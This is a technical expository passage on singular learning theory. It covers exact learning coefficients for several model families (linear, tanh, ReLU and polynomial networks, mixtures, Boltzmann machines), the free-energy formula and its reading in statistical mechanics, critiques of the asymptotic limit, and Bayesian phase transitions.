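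So the volume law holds for many ReLU networks, except that $\lambda$ can be zero. The argument doesn't show how to compute $\lambda$, and it concerns only $K$, the average over all possible data. The standard theorems about the free energy on a random sample assume analyticity, so they need a separate proof for ReLU networks.

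## Models whose learning coefficient is known exactly

Researchers have found the exact value of $\lambda$ for only a modest number of model families, because doing so requires checking every optimal point. The usual method is to find simple polynomials that generate the same ideal as $K$ and then resolve them by blow-ups. The resulting values are inputs to the model-selection criterion sBIC and the only ground truth for checking numerical estimates.

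### Two 2×2 matrices

A linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, with no activation function between them. With two 2×2 matrices $A$ and $B$, the output is $BAx$ plus Gaussian noise. This model has eight parameters, and a regular model with as many would have $\lambda=4$. If the true function is zero and the input has nonzero variance in every direction, $K$ lies between two constant multiples of $\|BA\|^2$, the sum of the squared entries of the product.

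Let $u$ be the entry of $B$ with the largest absolute value, and suppose it is the top left one (the other cases work the same way). Write

$$B=u\begin{pmatrix}1&p\\q&s\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a blow-up with Jacobian $|u|^3$, because $u$ scales the three other entries. If $A$ has rows $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, then $BA$ has rows $u(\alpha_1+p\alpha_2)$ and $u(q\alpha_1+s\alpha_2)$. Take $\alpha=\alpha_1+p\alpha_2$ and $c=s-pq$ as new coordinates. The second row becomes $u(q\alpha+c\,\alpha_2)$, and its first term is already a multiple of the first row. So $K$ has the same learning coefficient as

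$$u^2\big(\|\alpha\|^2+c^2\|\alpha_2\|^2\big).$$

The coefficient follows from the rules for sums and products. The two entries of $\alpha$ contribute 1/2 each, and the term $c^2\|\alpha_2\|^2$ contributes the smaller of 1/2 and 1, so the bracket has coefficient 3/2. The factor $u^2$ with its Jacobian has coefficient $(3+1)/2=2$. The product takes the smaller of these two coefficients, so $\lambda=3/2$ and $m=1$.

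The value 3/2 comes from pairs in which both matrices have rank one and $B$ sends every output of $A$ to zero. These pairs form a five-dimensional set in the eight-dimensional parameter space, which gives $(8-5)/2=3/2$. The pairs with $A=0$ or $B=0$ form only four-dimensional sets. Counting only the four dimensions of the symmetry $BA=(BG^{-1})(GA)$ would give $(8-4)/2=2$.

### Reduced-rank regression

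With $M$ inputs, $H$ hidden units, $N$ outputs and a true matrix of rank $r$, statisticians call the two-matrix network reduced-rank regression. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe solved it exactly in 2005. Their answer has four cases, and parity splits the first one:

| Condition | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three below, $M+N+H+r$ even | $\frac{MN}{2}-\frac{(M+N-H-r)^2}{8}$ | 1 |
| None of the three below, $M+N+H+r$ odd | The same plus $\frac18$ | 2 |
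| $N>M+H-r$ | $\frac{HM-Hr+Nr}{2}$ | 1 |
| $M>N+H-r$ | $\frac{HN-Hr+Mr}{2}$ | 1 |
| $H>M+N-r$ | $\frac{MN}{2}$ | 1 |

For $M=N=H=2$ and $r=0$, the first row gives $2-4/8=3/2$, which agrees with the direct calculation. A true matrix of rank 1 gives $\lambda=2$ with $m=2$, and one of rank 2 gives $\lambda=2$ with $m=1$.

A change of coordinates first separates the rank-$r$ part, which behaves like a regular model and contributes $r(M+N-r)/2$, from a product of two smaller matrices whose true value is zero. Every width in this product is reduced by $r$. The dimension of the set where the product is zero explains its contribution to $\lambda$. Requiring the first matrix to have rank $k$ imposes $(M-r-k)(H-r-k)$ conditions, and the second matrix must vanish on a $k$-dimensional space, which adds $k(N-r)$ more. Half the smallest total over all $k$, plus the regular part, equals $\lambda$ in every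 row of the table. In the odd case, two values of $k$ tie for the smallest total, which gives $m=2$.

The last row shows that $\lambda$ stops increasing once the hidden layer is wide enough. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a true function of zero, $\lambda$ is 5,000 for any hidden layer of 200 units or more, while half the parameter count keeps growing and reaches 100,000 at 1,000 units.

### Deep linear networks

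In 2024 Aoyagi extended the exact result to any number of weight matrices. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* points out that this result assumes the true function is linear, with a rank no larger than the width of the narrowest layer. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* restates the formula.

Subtract $r$ from every layer's width, counting the input and output as layers. Keep the $\ell+1$ smallest results, with $\ell$ chosen so that every kept width is at most $S/\ell$ and every discarded one is larger, where $S$ is the sum of the kept widths. Let $Q$ be the sum of their squares and $a$ the remainder when $S$ is divided by $\ell$. Then

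$$\lambda=\frac{r(M+N-r)}{2}+\frac{S^2}{4\ell}-\frac{Q}{4}+\frac{a(\ell-a)}{4\ell},\qquad m=a(\ell-a)+1.$$

The 2×2 network has $S=6$, $\ell=2$, $Q=12$ and $a=0$, so $\lambda=36/8-12/4=3/2$ again. Adding biases to every layer raises $\lambda$ by half the number of outputs, however deep the network is, because a change of coordinates merges all the biases into a single vector at the output.

For a network in which every layer has width 100 and the true function is zero, the formula gives:

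| Weight matrices | Half the parameter count | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 3,750 | 1 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 2,750 | 1 |
| 100 | 500,000 | 2,525 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5,000,000 | 2,525 | 90,001 |

Once there are at least as many matrices as units per layer, $\lambda$ stops falling and only the multiplicity changes. The decline also depends on the true function, since $\lambda$ is 5,000 at every depth if the true matrix has full rank.

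### Three-layer tanh networks

A network with one input, $H$ hidden tanh units and one output computes $\sum_h a_h\tanh(b_hx)$. When the true function is zero, expanding tanh in a power series shows that $K$ vanishes exactly when the sums $\sum_h a_hb_h^{2p-1}$ are zero for all $p=1,2,3,\dots$.

A volume estimate gives an upper bound on the learning coefficient. Restricting every input weight to $|b_h|\le\varepsilon^t$ leaves about $\varepsilon^{Ht}$ of the parameter space. The $p$-th sum is then at most of order $\varepsilon^{(2p-1)t}$, and it must be below about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. If the restriction on the input weights doesn't already ensure this, one combination of the output weights must also be restricted, which reduces the volume by another factor of $\varepsilon^{1/2-(2p-1)t}$. Adding the exponents with $t=1/(4k+2)$ gives $(H+k^2+k)/(4k+2)$, which is smallest when $k$ is $\sqrt H$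 rounded down.

That bound is the exact value, as Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, notes from earlier work:

$$\lambda=\frac{H+k^2+k}{4k+2},\qquad k=\lfloor\sqrt H\rfloor.$$

For two units, $\lambda=2/3$, the value in Watanabe's 1999 example. When the number of units $H$ is a perfect square, $\lambda=\sqrt H/2$, so $\lambda=5$ for 100 units and $\lambda=50$ for 10,000 units. By comparison, half the parameter count is $H$.

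*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) generalizes the bound to any number of inputs and outputs and to any analytic activation that is zero at zero, under mild conditions on the inputs. (Polynomial activations are covered only when the true function is zero.) The bound depends on a count of the monomials in the inputs that appear in the activation's power series, with one copy of each monomial per output. One takes copies in order of increasing degree until their total degree reaches the number of input weights on surplus units, meaning units the true function doesn't need. The last copy can be fractional, and the count can't exceed the number of output weights on those units. Then $\lambda$ is at most half the sum of this count and the number of weights on the true units. For tanh with one input and one output, the degrees are 1,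 3, 5 and so on, so a total degree of $H$ allows $\sqrt H$ monomials when $H$ is a perfect square. The swish activation, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, has degrees 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, so the same total degree can allow more monomials.

If the true function has tanh units, two arrangements of the surplus units could give the lowest value. The surplus units can have all their weights at zero, or they can copy the input weight of a true unit. With one input and one output, copying gives the lower value for up to eight surplus units, the two tie at nine, and zero weights give the lower value beyond that. The smaller value agrees with the exact result Aoyagi published in 2009 for networks with one input.

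With more inputs, the bound may not be tight. For the 2×2 linear network, the bound is 2, but the learning coefficient is 3/2. Kurumadani's proof considers only the charts where a certain matrix has full rank, and the minimum in the calculation above lies at $c=0$, where that matrix does not have full rank.

Watanabe also derives a growth rate for wide tanh networks with $M$ inputs and $N$ outputs, again with a true function of zero:

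$$\lambda\le\frac M2\Big(\frac{2}{(M-1)!}\Big)^{\frac1{M+1}}H^{\frac M{M+1}}N^{\frac1{M+1}}.$$

With two inputs the bound grows like $H^{2/3}$, and with many inputs it grows almost in proportion to $H$. He compares this with a network whose first layer is random and fixed, which is a regular model with $\lambda=HN/2$. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, he gives a bound of 13,737, compared with $\lambda=500{,}000$ for the network with the fixed first layer.

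The arithmetic is right, but the first figure is not a valid bound for that network. The formula holds as $H$ grows with $M$ fixed, and 10,000 units are far too few for 100 inputs. A polynomial in 100 variables can have 171,700 cubic monomials, so the network has too few units to get past the cubic terms. The finite-width bound from which Watanabe derives the formula gives 170,000 here, as does Kurumadani's rule. Learning the first layer therefore still lowers $\lambda$, but the guaranteed reduction is a factor of about 3, not 36.

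### ReLU networks

Kurumadani reports that Aoyagi has also obtained the coefficient for three-layer ReLU networks. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* sets up the problem by dividing the input space into regions based on which units are active. The network is linear on each region, and any unit that is inactive on all the data can be deleted.

The smallest family of ReLU networks shows how much the result can differ from the tanh case. Suppose the network has one input that can have either sign, one output and no biases, and the true function is zero. Where all the input weights are positive, the network outputs zero for negative $x$ and $x\sum_ha_hb_h$ for positive $x$. Only that sum has to be zero, so $\lambda=1/2$ for any number of units. Such a network can compute only functions that are linear on each side of zero, and adding units doesn't change this.

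The learning coefficient $\lambda$ of a deep ReLU network has a simple upper bound. Suppose the inputs are bounded, the units have biases, and a narrower network of the same depth with $d^*$ parameters computes the true function. The surplus units in the full network can be inactive on all the data, and they stay inactive when their weights change a little. There is therefore an open set of parameters on which $K$ depends on only $d^*$ of them, so $\lambda\le d^*/2$ however wide the full network is. Watanabe's 2024 review lists deep convolutional ReLU networks, with and without skip connections, among the models whose coefficients have been studied.

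### Mixtures, Boltzmann machines and factor analysis

A mixture of two normal distributions with variance one has three parameters, the two means and the mixing weight $a$. Suppose the true distribution is a standard normal. If $s$ is the mean of the mixture and $c$ is the distance between the two component means, the variance of the mixture exceeds one by $a(1-a)c^2$, and the higher cumulants add no new conditions. So $K$ has the same learning coefficient as $s^2+a^2(1-a)^2c^4$. The two terms contribute $1/2$ and $1/4$, which gives $3/4$, compared with $3/2$ for a regular model with three parameters. The binomial mixture that Kurumadani worked through has the same coefficient for the same reason.

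For $k$ components in $p$ dimensions and a true distribution with $k_0$ components, setting the surplus mixing weights to zero leaves the surplus means free. This gives the upper bound $\lambda\le(k-1+k_0p)/2$, which equals 1 in the example above. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues list Yamazaki and Watanabe's 2003 paper on mixtures among the exact results, but its title includes the words "upper bounds".

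A restricted Boltzmann machine is a model of binary data in which hidden binary units are connected to the visible ones but not to each other. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* cites exact values for it from Aoyagi's earlier work. The simplest case to derive has one hidden unit and no biases. Let the $p\ge2$ visible units take the values $\pm1$, with weights $w_1,\dots,w_p$, and let the true distribution be uniform. The correlation between units $i$ and $j$ is $\tanh w_i\tanh w_j$, and all other departures from uniformity are multiples of these correlations, so $K$ is comparable to $\sum_{i<j}w_i^2w_j^2$. One blow-up at the origin gives a factor of $u^4$ with Jacobian $|u|^{p-1}$, so $\lambda=p/4$, half the regular value of $p/2$.

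Factor analysis with one factor leads to the same polynomials. It models $p$ Gaussian variables as multiples of one hidden factor plus independent noise, so the covariance of variables $i$ and $j$ is the product of their multipliers. If the true variables are independent, the multipliers contribute $p/4$ to the learning coefficient and the noise variances contribute $p/2$, so $\lambda=3p/4$. A regular model with the same $2p$ parameters has $\lambda=p$. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues include factor analysis among the families with exact results.

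### Polynomial networks

Networks whose activation is a power, $x^\rho$, compute polynomials, which makes them the most accessible nonlinear deep networks. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues applied their two-parameter algorithm to networks that repeat one 2×2 matrix $L$ times, with entries that are polynomials in two parameters. For $\rho=2$ the exact coefficients at the origin, for depths one to five, are 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. Every value they computed fits

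$$\lambda=\frac{3(\rho-1)}{4(\rho^L-1)}.$$

The coefficient falls so fast because the output has degree $(\rho^L-1)/(\rho-1)$ in the matrix entries, which makes $K$ extremely flat near the origin as depth grows. The computation also soon becomes slow. At $\rho=3$ and depth five, it had not finished after an hour.

*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* studies polynomial networks that have separate weights in each layer and any number of parameters. The functions that such a network can compute form a geometric set, which can have singular points, called exceptional singularities, even where the network has no redundant units. Let $d'$ be the number of parameters minus the dimension of the network's symmetries. If those symmetries account for every direction in which the function stays the same to first order, at every optimal parameter, then $\lambda=d'/2$ and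 $m=1$, as at an ordinary function. This condition holds at nodes, where separate branches of the set cross, because each optimal parameter lies on only one branch. In one worked case, $d'=8$ and $\lambda=4$. The condition fails at a cusp, where some optimal parameter has an additional direction in which the function stays the same to first order. If the function changes to first order in only $r'<d'$ directions at such a parameter, and the parameter is in the interior of the domain, then $\lambda\le(d'+r')/4$, which is below $d'/2$.

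The first result gives exact values for some nonlinear deep networks, but only for true functions that need every unit, which excludes the redundancy that lowers $\lambda$ most in other models. The condition on flat directions must also hold at every optimal point. It holds automatically if every layer uses the same power $\rho$ and $\rho$ exceeds $9(D(D-1))^{L-1}$, where $D$ is the largest hidden width and $L$ is the number of weight matrices. For three matrices and hidden layers of ten units, the power must exceed 72,900. The result can still apply at lower powers, but the condition then has to be checked at the optimal points for the specific true function.

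No general exact formula is known for deep networks with standard activations when the true function is simpler than the network, and no exact value is known for any transformer. Lau and colleagues tested their sampling estimator on deep linear networks because they call these the most realistic setting in which theoretical coefficients are available.

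## The free-energy formula and its reading in statistical mechanics

The learning coefficient tells a Bayesian how large the marginal likelihood of a singular model is. Let $w_0$ be any optimal parameter setting. The theorem that Watanabe builds his criterion WBIC on gives the free energy, the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, as

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n+(1-m)\log\log n+O_p(1),$$

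where $O_p(1)$ is a random amount whose typical size doesn't grow with $n$. The first term is the loss of the best setting on the data and grows in proportion to $n$. The second is the cost of having only a small share of the prior on good settings. In a regular model $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$, which gives BIC, except that BIC uses the fitted $\hat w$ instead of $w_0$. That substitution changes the result by a bounded amount. The formula can't be applied directly, since $w_0$, $\lambda$ and $m$ all depend on the unknown true distribution, and estimators such as WBIC exist to get around this.

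### From volume to free energy

Write $K_n(w)=L_n(w)-L_n(w_0)$ for the excess training loss. The factor $e^{-nL_n(w_0)}$ comes out of the marginal likelihood and gives the first term. What remains is the integral of $e^{-nK_n}$ against the prior. Replace $K_n$ by its average $K$ for now, and group the settings by their loss level $\varepsilon$:

$$\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw=\int_0^\infty e^{-n\varepsilon}\,V'(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

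By the volume law, $V'(\varepsilon)$ is close to $c\lambda\,\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$ for small $\varepsilon$. Levels far above $1/n$ contribute almost nothing, so substitute $t=n\varepsilon$:

$$c\lambda\,n^{-\lambda}\int_0^\infty t^{\lambda-1}e^{-t}(\log n-\log t)^{m-1}dt\;\approx\;c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}.$$

The last step drops $\log t$, which is small next to $\log n$. Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The negative logarithm is $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant.

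For the tanh unit with a true function of zero, $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. With the same square and the same $K=\tfrac12a^2b^2$ as before, the constant is 0.47. At $n=10{,}000$ the successive approximations are:

| Approximation | Value |
|---|---|
| BIC penalty, $\log n$ | 9.21 |
| $\tfrac12\log n$ | 4.61 |
| $\tfrac12\log n-\log\log n$ | 2.38 |
| The same plus the constant | 2.85 |
| Direct calculation | 2.72 |

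BIC omits the constant term, so it is fairer to compare the cross with an actual bowl, $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$, on the same square. The bowl's free energy is 8.76. The marginal likelihood of the cross is therefore about 420 times that of the bowl, although both have two parameters and fit equally well.

### The random training loss

The posterior depends on $K_n$ rather than $K$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $F_n-nL_n(w_0)$ over datasets is at most $-\log\int e^{-nK}\varphi\,dw$ at any sample size. Ignoring the noise in $K_n$ therefore overstates the free energy on average, and the harder step is to show that the overstatement is small.

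In the tanh example, replace $\tanh(bx)$ by $bx$. The noise then enters through a single number, $\xi=\sum x_iy_i/\sqrt n$, which is roughly standard normal, and

$$nK_n\approx\tfrac12na^2b^2-\sqrt n\,ab\,\xi.$$

Completing the square shows that the noise multiplies the integral by about $e^{\xi^2/2}$, so it lowers the free energy by about $\xi^2/2$. This reduction averages one half however large $n$ is, and it is the random part of the $O_p(1)$ term.

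For the general case, let $f(x,w)=\log p(x|w_0)-\log p(x|w)$, whose average over data is $K(w)$. Watanabe requires *relatively finite variance*, meaning that near the optimal set, $K(w)\ge c_0\,\mathbb{E}[f(x,w)^2]$ for some constant $c_0>0$. The sum $nK_n$ then differs from $nK$ by noise of order $\sqrt{nK}$. This noise is about one where $nK$ is about one, which is the region that contributes most to the integral, and it is small relative to $nK$ where $nK$ is large.

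That argument treats one setting at a time, and the proof needs all of them at once. The obvious way is to divide $f$ by $\sqrt K$ and show that the ratio behaves well, but the ratio has no limit at an optimal point. Even for a bowl, it depends on the direction of approach. Blow-ups solve this by making the direction a coordinate. In each chart of the resolution, $f(x,g(u))=u^k a(x,u)$, where $u^k$ is short for $u_1^{k_1}\cdots u_d^{k_d}$ and $a$ is analytic in $u$. It follows that

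$$nK_n(g(u))=n\,u^{2k}-\sqrt n\,u^k\,\xi_n(u),$$

where the random function $\xi_n$ converges to a Gaussian process as $n$ grows. This has the same form as the two-parameter example, with a noise term that now varies over the resolved space. Hironaka's theorem thus does two jobs in the proof: it gives $\lambda$, and it keeps the noise under control.

### When the truth lies outside the model

The theorem assumes the same compact parameter set and conditions on the prior as the volume law. At least one optimal setting must lie in the interior of that set, and all optimal settings must give the same distribution. The function $f$ must be analytic in $w$ and have at least six finite moments. It must also have relatively finite variance, which is the condition most likely to fail.

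A realizable truth satisfies this condition automatically. Probabilities add up to one, so $\mathbb{E}[e^{-f}]=1$ and therefore $K=\mathbb{E}[e^{-f}-1+f]$, which is about $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ when $f$ is small. The condition also holds for unrealizable truths that are regular for the model. It holds too for regression problems in which the network can represent the true function but the noise isn't Gaussian, provided the outputs and the noise variance are bounded. In both of these cases the formula keeps its form, but its first term is larger because the best achievable loss is above the entropy of the truth.

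The condition can fail when the truth is out of reach and the optimum is degenerate. Take two-dimensional Gaussian data with identity covariance and true mean $(0,1)$, and a model that allows only the means $(w,w^2/2)$ for $w$ between $-1$ and $1$. The best setting is $w=0$, and $K=w^4/8$, so $\lambda=1/4$. But $f$ changes in proportion to $w$, with variance close to $w^2$, which is far more than $K$. So

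$$nK_n\approx\tfrac18nw^4-\sqrt n\,w\,\xi,$$

with $\xi$ standard normal again. The minimum is near $w=(2\xi)^{1/3}n^{-1/6}$, and its value is about $-0.94\,|\xi|^{4/3}n^{1/3}$. With $\xi=1$ and 10,000 observations this is $-20$, while $\lambda\log n$ is only 2.3. The sample noise swamps the geometry, and more data makes this worse.

Watanabe notes in his 2024 review that the free energy behaves differently when the relatively finite variance condition fails. Real data are never exactly realizable and large networks are close to degenerate, so applying the formula to them requires an assumption that the theorem doesn't establish.

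### Energy, entropy and temperature

The same review lists the correspondence with statistical mechanics, which researchers in several fields had noticed well before singular learning theory. A physical system with states $w$ and energy $H(w)$ spends time in each state in proportion to $e^{-\beta H(w)}$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. If the energy is the loss, this distribution over states is the posterior.

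| Statistics | Statistical mechanics |
|---|---|
| Parameter setting $w$ | State |
| Data | Random interactions between particles |
| Total training loss $nL_n(w)$ | Energy |
| Posterior | Equilibrium distribution |
| Marginal likelihood | Partition function |
| $V'(\varepsilon)$ | Density of states |
| $\log V(\varepsilon)$ | Entropy of the states up to excess loss $\varepsilon$ |

The closest physical analogues are spin glasses, magnets whose couplings are random but fixed. The derivation above is the standard way to get a partition function from a density of states. Zach Furman describes much of the theory as an asymptotic analysis of that one function.

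If the energy is the total loss, the inverse temperature is $\beta=1$. If the energy is the average loss per observation, the inverse temperature is $n$, so more data corresponds to a colder system. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) uses the second convention. The correspondence is imperfect because each new observation also changes the energy function slightly.

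In physics, free energy is energy minus entropy when the temperature is one. Similarly, $F_n$ is exactly the posterior average of $nL_n$ plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior to the prior. If $m=1$ and the noise is left out, $nK$ has a gamma distribution under the posterior, with mean and variance both equal to $\lambda$. The mean is the excess energy. For a regular model it is $d/2$, which is the equipartition theorem: each quadratic coordinate has half a unit of thermal energy. So $\lambda$ is half the number of quadratic coordinates that would have the same energy. The variance is the heat capacity, and LaMont and Wiggins call its counterpart in inference the learning capacity.

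Most of the excess free energy comes from entropy. For the tanh cross at $n=10{,}000$, the excess energy is 0.40 and the entropy term is 2.32, the same as for a posterior spread uniformly over about 10% of the square. For the bowl, the excess energy is 1 and the entropy term is 7.76, which corresponds to 0.04% of the square.

The excess energy, written $\lambda(n)$, is the posterior average of $nK$ without noise. It is the slope of the free energy, minus its first term, against $\log n$. For the cross it is 0.40, still below $\lambda=0.5$. Most of this gap comes from the multiplicity, since the free-energy formula gives a slope of $\tfrac12-1/\log n=0.39$. The gap between $\lambda(n)$ and $\lambda$ could be far wider in a large network.

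### Whether the limit arrives in time

Dmitry Vaintrob argues this point further in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts the theorem but doubts, for two reasons, that it describes real networks at any sample size they will ever be trained on.

Exact singularities are fragile. Almost any small change to the loss removes them, apart from those that the architecture's symmetries force. But a near-singularity can have much the same effect at finite $n$, as with the tanh unit and the true function $\varepsilon x$. If $K=\tfrac12(a^2+\delta^2b^2)$ with $\delta=0.001$, then $\lambda=1$, but until $n$ approaches a million, $\lambda(n)$ is about 1/2, the value for a model in which $K$ does not depend on $b$. At those sample sizes, the idealized model is more useful than the true limit.

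That rescue relies on a clear gap between steep and nearly flat directions. Vaintrob considers training two matrices so that their product approximates a given weight matrix whose singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions) fall off as a power law, roughly $i^{-0.3}$ to $i^{-0.5}$. He reports that no cutoff between "large" and "zero" singular values gives the right growth of the free energy, though he leaves out much of the calculation. A simpler model shows why a power law is a problem. Let $K=\tfrac12\sum_i w_i^2/i^2$, with a standard normal prior on a very large number of parameters. Then $\lambda(n)=\tfrac12\sum_i n/(n+i^2)$, which is 78 at $n=10{,}000$ and 785 at $n=1{,}000{,}000$. It keeps growing like $\sqrt n$ until $\sqrt n$ is comparable to the number of parameters. BIC fails on this model too, even though the model is regular, so the problem comes from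 high dimension rather than singularity.

The other reason is that the error at finite $n$ can be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. Vaintrob's example is a network that learns addition modulo a number. A "mean-field" calculation from physics treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from a common distribution. To first order, the free energy is then a fixed amount per neuron. That amount is a numerical integral over the distribution, so no single singularity determines it and there is no reason to expect it to be rational.

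His second post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, considers a network with an exact singularity. It has 128 tanh units, one input and no biases, and the true function is zero. The exact formula for three-layer tanh networks gives $\lambda = 260/46$, or about 5.65, but he took $\lambda$ to be 64 and argued that measured values would stay far below that until $n$ was astronomically large. According to the comments on the post, a reader and Watanabe pointed out the error, and Vaintrob agreed.

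How much of the argument survives? Vaintrob splits the network's output into Hermite polynomials, a standard set of independent components for Gaussian inputs. For input weights of at most one, the squared size of component $k$ falls roughly like $e^{-\pi\sqrt k}$, and components far below $1/n$ have no effect on the posterior. Only odd components occur, and each one that matters adds at most 1/2 to $\lambda(n)$. Reaching 64 takes 128 of them, which needs $n$ around $10^{22}$. Reaching 5.65 takes only 12, and a few million observations might be enough. (These thresholds ignore constant factors, and they are lower limits.)

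The example is therefore much weaker at 128 units than he first claimed. It gets stronger with width, since the same estimate for 10,000 units is $10^{19}$ observations. The weights also approach the singularity very slowly. The volume estimate behind the exact formula gives a typical input weight of about $n^{-1/46}$ for 128 units, so halving it takes about 70 trillion times as much data. In Vaintrob's sampling experiment, $\lambda(n)$ grew like $(\log n)^2$ over the range he tried, although he warns that sampling at low temperature is unreliable.

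The argument also depends on the activation function. A reader gave the example of a two-layer linear network, whose $\lambda$ stops growing with width, and Vaintrob accepted that its coefficient is much lower. The same comments distinguish two idealizations that are both called "infinite data". The first replaces $L_n$ with the population loss $L$, and the full proof accounts for the difference. The second, which is disputed, lets $\lambda\log n$ dominate everything else.

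Defenders of the theory reply that every asymptotic expansion has this weakness, including the Laplace approximation, and that people routinely use such expansions successfully. That is fair, but somebody still has to check each case. Vaintrob thinks $\lambda(n)$ measured in networks reflects something real about complexity at the scale of the measurement, but he objects to calling it a property of a singularity.

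### Bounds at every sample size, and limits in which the model grows

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, avoid the limit. A PAC-Bayes bound caps the average loss of settings drawn from a posterior, with high probability over datasets and at a stated sample size. They assume a stronger form of relatively finite variance, which controls the tails of $f$ as well as its variance, and a posterior tempered to a low enough $\beta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior average of $K$ is then at most

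$$\frac An\Big[\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+\log\frac2\delta+C\Big].$$

The constant $A$ depends on $\beta$ and the noise. For squared loss with outputs of at most one and noise of variance one, their conditions make it at least 144, so the bound is loose. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $n$, but it can depend on the size of the model, so Vaintrob's objection applies again.

Their matrix-completion theorem is an example, where the task is to recover a matrix from noisy samples of its entries by fitting a product of two thin matrices. For a 100×100 matrix of rank 2 and an inner width of 10, $\lambda=582$. (When the dimensions, width and rank add up to an odd number, the $\lambda$ they print is 1/4 lower than Aoyagi and Watanabe's.) The proof gives $C$ only up to an unstated factor. If that factor is one, and outputs and noise are as above, $C$ is about 270,000, and $\lambda\log n$ exceeds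 it only beyond $n=10^{200}$. The true constant may be much smaller, but the fact that the bound holds at every $n$ isn't evidence that $\lambda$ determines its size at any realistic $n$.

An earlier line of their proof, before $\lambda$ appears, is more useful for this dispute. There the bracket contains $-\log\int e^{-c'nK}\varphi\,dw$ for a constant $c'$, and this version holds for any number of parameters. The integral is at least $V(1/(c'n))/e$, because $e^{-c'nK}$ is at least $1/e$ wherever $K\le1/(c'n)$. So the volume of good settings at the scale $1/n$ bounds the loss whether or not the volume law holds at that scale.

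Singular learning theory fixes $d$ and lets $n$ grow, which corresponds in physics to cooling a system of fixed size towards absolute zero. Physicists more often take the thermodynamic limit, in which the temperature is fixed and the free energy grows in proportion to the number of particles. The closest equivalent in learning is to let $n$ and $d$ grow together. A term like $\lambda\log n$ with $\lambda$ fixed is then negligible, and the terms that the formula groups into $O_p(1)$ can dominate. Even Watanabe's result for wide tanh networks, where $\lambda$ grows more slowly than the width, takes $n$ to infinity before widening the network. Watanabe says in his 2024 review that models with a uniform structure, such as a plain inner product of inputs and weights, do have a thermodynamic limit. He suspects that layered networks with complicated singularities may not, and leaves open how to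 study them at large scale without one.

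## How the posterior chooses between regions of parameter space

The free-energy formula describes the whole parameter space, and only the best parameter settings matter as the sample size goes to infinity. At a finite sample size, a network usually has several kinds of solution that differ in loss and degeneracy. Applying the formula to each kind separately predicts which one has the most posterior probability.

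### A free energy for each region

Divide the parameter space into regions $W_1,\dots,W_R$, and let $Z_i$ be the part of the marginal likelihood that comes from region $i$:

$$Z_i=\int_{W_i}e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw,\qquad F_i=-\log Z_i.$$

The $Z_i$ add up to the marginal likelihood, so the posterior probability of region $i$ is $Z_i/\sum_jZ_j$. The region with the lowest local free energy $F_i$ therefore has the highest probability. The total free energy lies between the lowest $F_i$ and that value minus $\log R$.

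Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, build the next step on Watanabe's work. If a region has its best setting in its interior and meets the theorem's other conditions, the free-energy formula holds for that region alone:

$$F_i\approx nL_i+\lambda_i\log n+c_i.$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss at the region's best setting and $\lambda_i$ is the learning coefficient there. The last term, $c_i$, collects everything that grows more slowly, including the prior's density near that setting. The log odds between two regions are then

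$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}\approx n(L_j-L_i)+(\lambda_j-\lambda_i)\log n+(c_j-c_i).$$

Within a single model, the posterior balances loss against $\lambda$, much as a statistician balances fit against parameter count when comparing models. This is the singular model selection principle, which Chen and colleagues call internal model selection. If two regions have the same loss, each unit by which $\lambda$ is lower multiplies a region's odds by $n$. With $n = 10{,}000$ observations, a solution whose $\lambda$ is lower by 2 is about 100 million times more probable, ignoring constant factors. If the losses differ, the region with lower loss is more probable once $n$ is large enough, because the loss term scales with $n$ and the $\lambda$ term only with $\log n$.

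Relatively finite variance holds automatically when a model can reproduce the true distribution. A region that excludes the best parameters can't do this, even if the whole model can, so Chen and colleagues have to assume the condition for each region.

### A worked transition

Suppose the simpler of two regions has a loss 0.01 higher and a $\lambda$ 10 lower. Ignoring constants, the posterior shifts from the simpler region to the other as $n$ passes the point where $0.01n=10\log n$, or $n/\log n=1{,}000$, which gives $n\approx9{,}118$.

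| $n$ | Extra loss of the simpler region, $0.01n$ | Its saving in complexity, $10\log n$ | Its share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69.1 | Almost 100% |
| 8,600 | 86.0 | 90.6 | 99% |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 50% |
| 9,600 | 96.0 | 91.7 | 1.3% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99.0 | Almost 0% |

Such a shift of posterior mass from one region to another is a Bayesian phase transition. This one is fairly sharp because the difference in $\lambda$, written $\Delta\lambda$, is large. Near the threshold, a 1% increase in $n$ changes the log odds by about $0.01\,\Delta\lambda(\log n-1)$. When $\Delta\lambda$ is only 1 or 2, the transition is gradual.

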